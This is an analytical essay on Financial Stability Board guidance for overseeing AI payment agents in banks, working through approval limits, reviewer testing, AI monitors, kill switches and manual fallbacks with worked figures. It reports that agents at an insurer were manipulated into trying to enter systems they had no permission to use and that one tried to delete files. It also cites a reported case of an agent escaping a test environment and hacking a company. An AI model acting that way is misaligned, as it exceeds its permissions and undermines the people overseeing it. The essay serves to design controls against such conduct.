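DIGIT describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Narrow permissions limit the harm from such attempts, but they also make the agent stop and ask for access more often. Staff who tire of these requests may give the agent more access than it needs.

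The FSB suggests requiring a person's approval or dual authorisation when agents handle transactions above a certain value. A stricter option is to keep the agent out of the payment system, so that it prepares payments and a person sends them. Dual authorisation works because two people are less likely to make the same mistake or take part in the same fraud. Two agents built on the same model offer much less protection, and so does a second person who signs because the first one did.

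The bank should also keep records of the agent's main steps, the tools and data it used, and how it judged whether it had succeeded. These records soon become too long to read. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the FSB considers real-time human monitoring impractical when an agent takes hundreds of intermediate steps. At 200 steps per payment, 10,000 payments a day would produce two million entries. The records therefore help mainly after something has gone wrong, and only if they are accurate. A log that the payment system writes, and that the agent can't edit, is better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

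### How to spot a rubber stamp

The FSB's draft recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. It also recommends rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, which would help staff who lose out when they stop to investigate.

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that a reviewer is approving payments without checking them. Suppose 1% of payments are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches half of them and never refuses a correct one. She would still approve 200 payments in a row about 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰). The chance of her approving 1,000 in a row is below 1%, so a run that long is stronger evidence, but by then someone who approves everything would have let through about ten bad payments.

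A faster way to test reviewers is to plant mistakes, as a lender can do with bad loan applications. If a bank adds ten false payments to the queue, a reviewer who catches half of them on average will miss all ten only about once in 1,000 tests. A reviewer who knows that the bank watches her approval rate could refuse a few payments at random to look attentive, but this would rarely catch the planted ones. The test takes up her time, and the bank must ensure that any false payment she approves is never sent.

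### What changed between June and October

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, and that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. The draft mentioned approval for actions that were high-risk or outside an agent's original scope only as one item in a long list of measures that firms take. CNA links regulators' wider concern to a series of incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

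Clear triggers are better than a requirement for "appropriate" oversight because an inspector can test them. If payments above £10,000 need a signature, she can search the records for any that went out without one. Under the vaguer rule, she would have to argue with the bank about what was appropriate.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison was partly useful, because employees have identity cards and job descriptions and lose their access when they leave. But a manager can usually use an employee's record to predict roughly what he will do next month. The final guidance warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It adds that their behaviour can change when they get new tools or prompts, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*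 (2026) reports. A bank that relied on an agent's good three-year record, as it would on an employee's, might overlook that the supplier had replaced the model last week.

### The case for flexible guidance

None of these practices is binding, and firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk. Large financial firms prefer this approach. JPMorganChase told the FSB that it strongly supported outcome-focused practices proportionate to an AI system's use and impact. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) argued for technology-neutral principles instead of detailed rules.

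There is a good argument against detailed, uniform rules. A rule that a person must approve everything an agent does would treat an agent that sorts e-mails like one that sends money. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly, and one written for chatbots in 2023 might have been no use for agents. The UK's FCA takes a similar view. It published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice in October and told firms that no single approach fits all of them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026).

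However, the firm that decides which safeguards are proportionate also has to pay for them. In the game between two lenders, both dropped human review unless they faced a charge for doing so, and voluntary guidance doesn't impose one. Supervisors might impose one indirectly, since Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will influence how they oversee banks. Supervisors could also let each bank choose its method but require it to prove the result, for example that it can stop any agent within five minutes and still make its urgent payments that day.

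Guidance for individual firms can also miss risks that build up across many of them. The advocacy group Better Markets calls the draft's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". Stephen T, an individual respondent to the consultation, points out that an activity can be low-risk at each bank but high-risk in total.

There is also little evidence on how well the practices work. The draft's case studies describe what particular firms did. One large bank, for instance, tested a new AI model for its trading business, found that it didn't consistently beat the existing non-AI model, and postponed using it. That was probably a sensible decision, but a case study can't show how many mistakes a practice prevents, because it doesn't include similar firms that didn't follow it.

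### Approving 200 payments instead of 10,000

Suppose a bank's AI agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours, or about 72 people on seven-hour shifts. If only the 2% above a value limit need approval, the bank has 200 payments to review. That takes ten hours, so two people can do it.

Those two people may review most of the money. For example, the limit might be £10,000, with the 200 payments above it averaging £50,000 and the other 9,800 averaging £400. The large payments would then total £10 million and the small ones £3.9 million, so the bank would review 72% of the money with a thirty-sixth of the staff.

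But a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. A criminal who gains control of the agent can steal £1 million in 125 payments of £8,000 without needing approval for any of them. A fault could lose the same amount if it made the agent pay one £8,000 invoice 125 times. The agent could send almost £98 million a day in amounts just under £10,000 without exceeding its usual number of small payments.

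The bank therefore needs a limit on the daily total as well. The table shows the most that could go out without anyone's approval.

| Limits on the agent | Most it could send in 9,800 small payments |
|---|---|
| £10,000 per payment | Almost £98 million |
| The same, plus £5 million a day in total | £5 million |
| The same, plus £20,000 a day to any one recipient | £5 million, but only £20,000 to each recipient |

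The limit per recipient would stop the £8,000 payments after two, since a third would bring the total to £24,000. A criminal could get around it by using 100 bank accounts, but that takes more work than using one. The daily limit has to cover all the bank's agents together, because 20 agents with separate limits of £5 million could send £100 million a day between them.

These limits also stop some legitimate payments. If the small payments double to £7.8 million at the end of the month, the agent will reach its daily limit with almost £3 million still to pay, perhaps including wages. A manager may then raise the limit to pay the wages and forget to lower it. The bank could avoid this by making every increase expire at midnight.

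A bank can sensibly choose payments for review by the recipient's details as well as by value. A payment to a new recipient, or to a supplier whose account number has just changed, is riskier than the same amount sent to a landlord every month. If 1% of the small payments go to new recipients, reviewing them adds 98 payments to the workload, and the bank needs a third reviewer.

Most errors would still get past the reviewers. If 1% of payments are wrong whatever their size, the 200 large payments contain about two of the day's 100 errors. The other 98 involve less money, but some could leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff. Nobody seems to have measured how many bad payments an approval limit stops in a working bank. Experiments on human reviewers suggest that the number depends heavily on whether the two people have time to think and a reason to object.

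### Giving an agent more authority in stages

A bank can start an agent on small payments and raise its limit as it proves reliable. The FSB's draft suggests limiting agents' contact with outside systems until the firm is confident the agents can deal with those systems safely. Such limits keep early mistakes small but delay the savings from using agents.

To be reasonably sure that an agent makes serious errors in fewer than one payment in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 payments in a row without one. If the agent makes a serious error in a fraction p of payments, the chance that it makes none in n payments is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to about 5% when n is 3/p, which is 30,000 when p is one in 10,000.

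At 10,000 payments a day, the bank can collect 30,000 in three days. But most are small, and the bank wants to know whether the agent can handle large ones. At 200 large payments a day, collecting 30,000 takes 150 working days. If the supplier changes the model every month, the bank gets perhaps 20 working days, or 4,000 large payments, with each version. Even if the agent made no serious errors in those 4,000, the bank could conclude only that they occur in fewer than about one large payment in 1,300.

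The bank could test each new version of the agent on 30,000 old payments before letting it handle real ones. The test might take a few hours and would catch many faults, but not those that appear only when the agent deals with new suppliers or with criminals who adapt to it. Records from ordinary times also can't show how the agent would behave in a crisis, so giving it more authority after every good year leads to wrong-way risk.

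One protection is a fixed limit on the agent's authority that no record of good performance can raise. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) goes further, arguing that developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code beyond preset constraints, because such agents could override human control. It argues that agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Without settling that question for all AI, a bank can decide that no payment agent may change its own limits or create another agent with wider ones. The bank also needs rules that reduce an agent's authority automatically, so that one whose error rate doubles goes back to small payments without waiting for a meeting.

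### Who watches the agent?

Monitoring can find some of the errors that approval limits miss. The FSB recommends assigning it to staff who didn't help design the system, since designers have a reason to believe it works. It also accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, while people and firms remain accountable for the result. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes the need for AI monitoring to the limits of human review at scale.

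Suppose an AI monitor checks all 10,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 80 of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones.

| | Review above £10,000 | Review what the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to review | 200 | 278 |
| Errors among them | About 2 | 80 |
| Reviewers needed | 2 | 2 |

The same number of people now see 40 times as many errors. The bank would still keep the value limit, because the monitor misses 20 errors and one of them could be a £5 million payment.

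The monitor is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If both run on the same model, for example, the monitor might detect only 20 of the 100 errors. It would then flag 218 payments instead of 278, so the reviewers would have less to do and the agent would seem to be improving. The bank can't tell from the number of alerts whether the agent has improved or the monitor has got worse. It can find out by testing the monitor with planted false payments, as it does with human reviewers.

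Anthropic's shop showed this weakness when an AI chief executive running on the same model approved most of the lenient treatment it should have prevented. The FSB's draft recommends testing AI models by comparing them with systems that use different data or methods, and such systems could also help with monitoring. A simple program that checks whether each payment matches an order and a delivery note can't judge unusual cases, but persuasive wording in an invoice won't affect its result.

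The trial in which ratings from other language models improved physicians' diagnoses gives some reason for optimism. But a physician made every decision in that trial, which is very different from a monitor checking an agent as it makes thousands of payments.

Customers can also monitor a bank's decisions if the bank lets them appeal. Suppose a bank refuses 5,000 applications a month, 200 of them wrongly. If 10% of the people it wrongly refused appeal, and 2% of the others do, it receives 116 appeals. Reviewing them at half an hour each takes 58 hours, less than half of one person's working month. The appeals correct at most 20 of the 200 mistakes.

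Appeals are more useful if someone looks for patterns in them. If 15 of the 20 wrongly refused applicants who appealed had recently changed jobs, the lender could recheck everyone it refused who had recently changed jobs, including those who never appealed. The Post Office missed this chance by treating each subpostmaster's complaint separately. Appeals fail if the lender sends them back to the same AI system or makes them so tedious that people give up.

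### Switching off a system the bank depends on

Staff need a way to stop the agent once they discover a fault. Knight Capital needed 45 minutes to stop its trading program. If an agent makes 1,000 payments an hour, the same delay would leave staff with 750 more payments to check. That is more than five people could check in a day, and they may never recover some of the money.

A kill switch is cheap to build compared with employing 72 reviewers, but it can fail. An instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it, so the payment system should be able to reject anything that carries the agent's identifier or comes from its sub-agents. Staff also need to know when to use the switch, and Knight's managers had no clear guidance on this. A bank could require the duty manager to stop the agent if it sends twice the usual amount in ten minutes, and promise not to punish her for a false alarm.

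Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a kill switch would be as practical as the authorities hope, because perhaps nobody knows how the financial system would function with one of its main engines turned off. The same problem applies to a single bank that makes all its payments through an AI agent. Its managers have the authority to shut the agent down, but they may leave a faulty one running if shutting it down would also stop wages and mortgage payments.

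The FSB's draft suggests a way around this. A kill switch can range from a complete shutdown to a gradual one, in which people take over the AI system's work. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 payments an hour are regular ones to known recipients, which simple software with fixed rules can send without the agent. The bank has 12 people who still know how to make the other 300 by hand, and each can complete ten an hour.

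| Who makes the payments | Payments per hour |
|---|---|
| Fixed-rule software | 700 |
| 12 trained staff | 120 |
| Nobody, so they wait | 180 |

The bank would have to choose which 180 payments to delay, but most customers would hardly notice. It would need 30 trained people to avoid any delays. Without the simple software, the 12 staff could make only 12% of the payments, and the managers would again have to choose between a faulty agent and a stoppage.

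Gradual reversion is therefore a good reply to the objection only if the bank has kept the people and the older software, and can hand the work over to them faster than the fault spreads. A bank can ration its payments for a day, but a trading firm may lose its capital in an hour.

A kill switch also works less well if many banks use theirs at once. Stephen T warns that simultaneous automatic cut-offs could strain liquidity, the cash banks have available for payments. If ten banks use the same model and a bad update trips all their kill switches, each bank stops receiving money from the other nine while it still has urgent payments to make. US exchanges coordinate trading halts to avoid pushing trouble from one market into another, but banks that set their own triggers have no such arrangement. A central bank could lend them cash until payments resumed, provided it knew the cause was a software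 fault and not a bank run.

### A second supplier

If its supplier has an outage, releases a bad update or suddenly raises prices, the bank might switch to another company's model. To have that option, it has to connect and test two systems instead of one, and keep testing both as they change.

A contract with a second supplier doesn't guarantee that a bank can switch to it successfully. The standby model may respond differently to the bank's instructions, or the supplier may not have enough computing power. If ten banks have named the same backup supplier and it has room for only two, eight will discover that they can't switch during an emergency if all ten need to switch at once.

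A bank can reduce these risks by sending a tenth of its payments through the second model every day. Staff then know that it works, and increasing its share is easier than starting from nothing. The bank could instead run both models on every payment and have people review the payments on which the models disagree, but this would roughly double what it pays for AI, and both models could still make the same mistake.

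Even a perfect second AI supplier gives people back only limited control. A bank that can leave its first supplier has more bargaining power in any dispute about updates or prices. But it still can't operate without AI, and its staff may understand the new system no better than the old one.

### Practising without the AI

A manual fallback protects a bank even if every AI supplier fails, but only if people can still do the work. Drills test whether they can. In a good drill, the bank switches off the agent for a whole day and counts how many real payments its 12 trained staff complete. If each person completes six an hour instead of ten, the bank knows that it has to delay 228 payments an hour instead of 180, and can train more people before it needs them. A drill may also reveal that the staff look up account numbers in a database that only the agent keeps up to date.

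If all 12 practise for one day a month, the drills take 144 working days a year, about two thirds of a full-time job. That is little staff time for a bank that sends £13.9 million a day. But drills can make a firm too confident if managers announce them weeks ahead and hold them on the quietest day of the month. Staff would face a real failure when they were least ready, possibly with customers on the phone and some of the agent's payments already wrong.

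A more expensive approach is to make practice part of the daily work. The bank could pick 200 payments at random each day and have people prepare them without seeing the agent's version. At six minutes per payment, this takes three people. They keep their skills, and the bank can compare their results with the agent's to estimate how often each is wrong. It would be harder for the agent to hide a growing error rate from this comparison than from a reviewer who had already seen its answer.

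It isn't clear how much practice people need to be able to take over from AI. UNFI's staff kept some deliveries going by hand after years of relying on software, but warehouse workers could see the boxes they had to move. The judgement needed to assess a borrower may fade faster, but few credit analysts have yet had to work without an AI agent after years of working with one.
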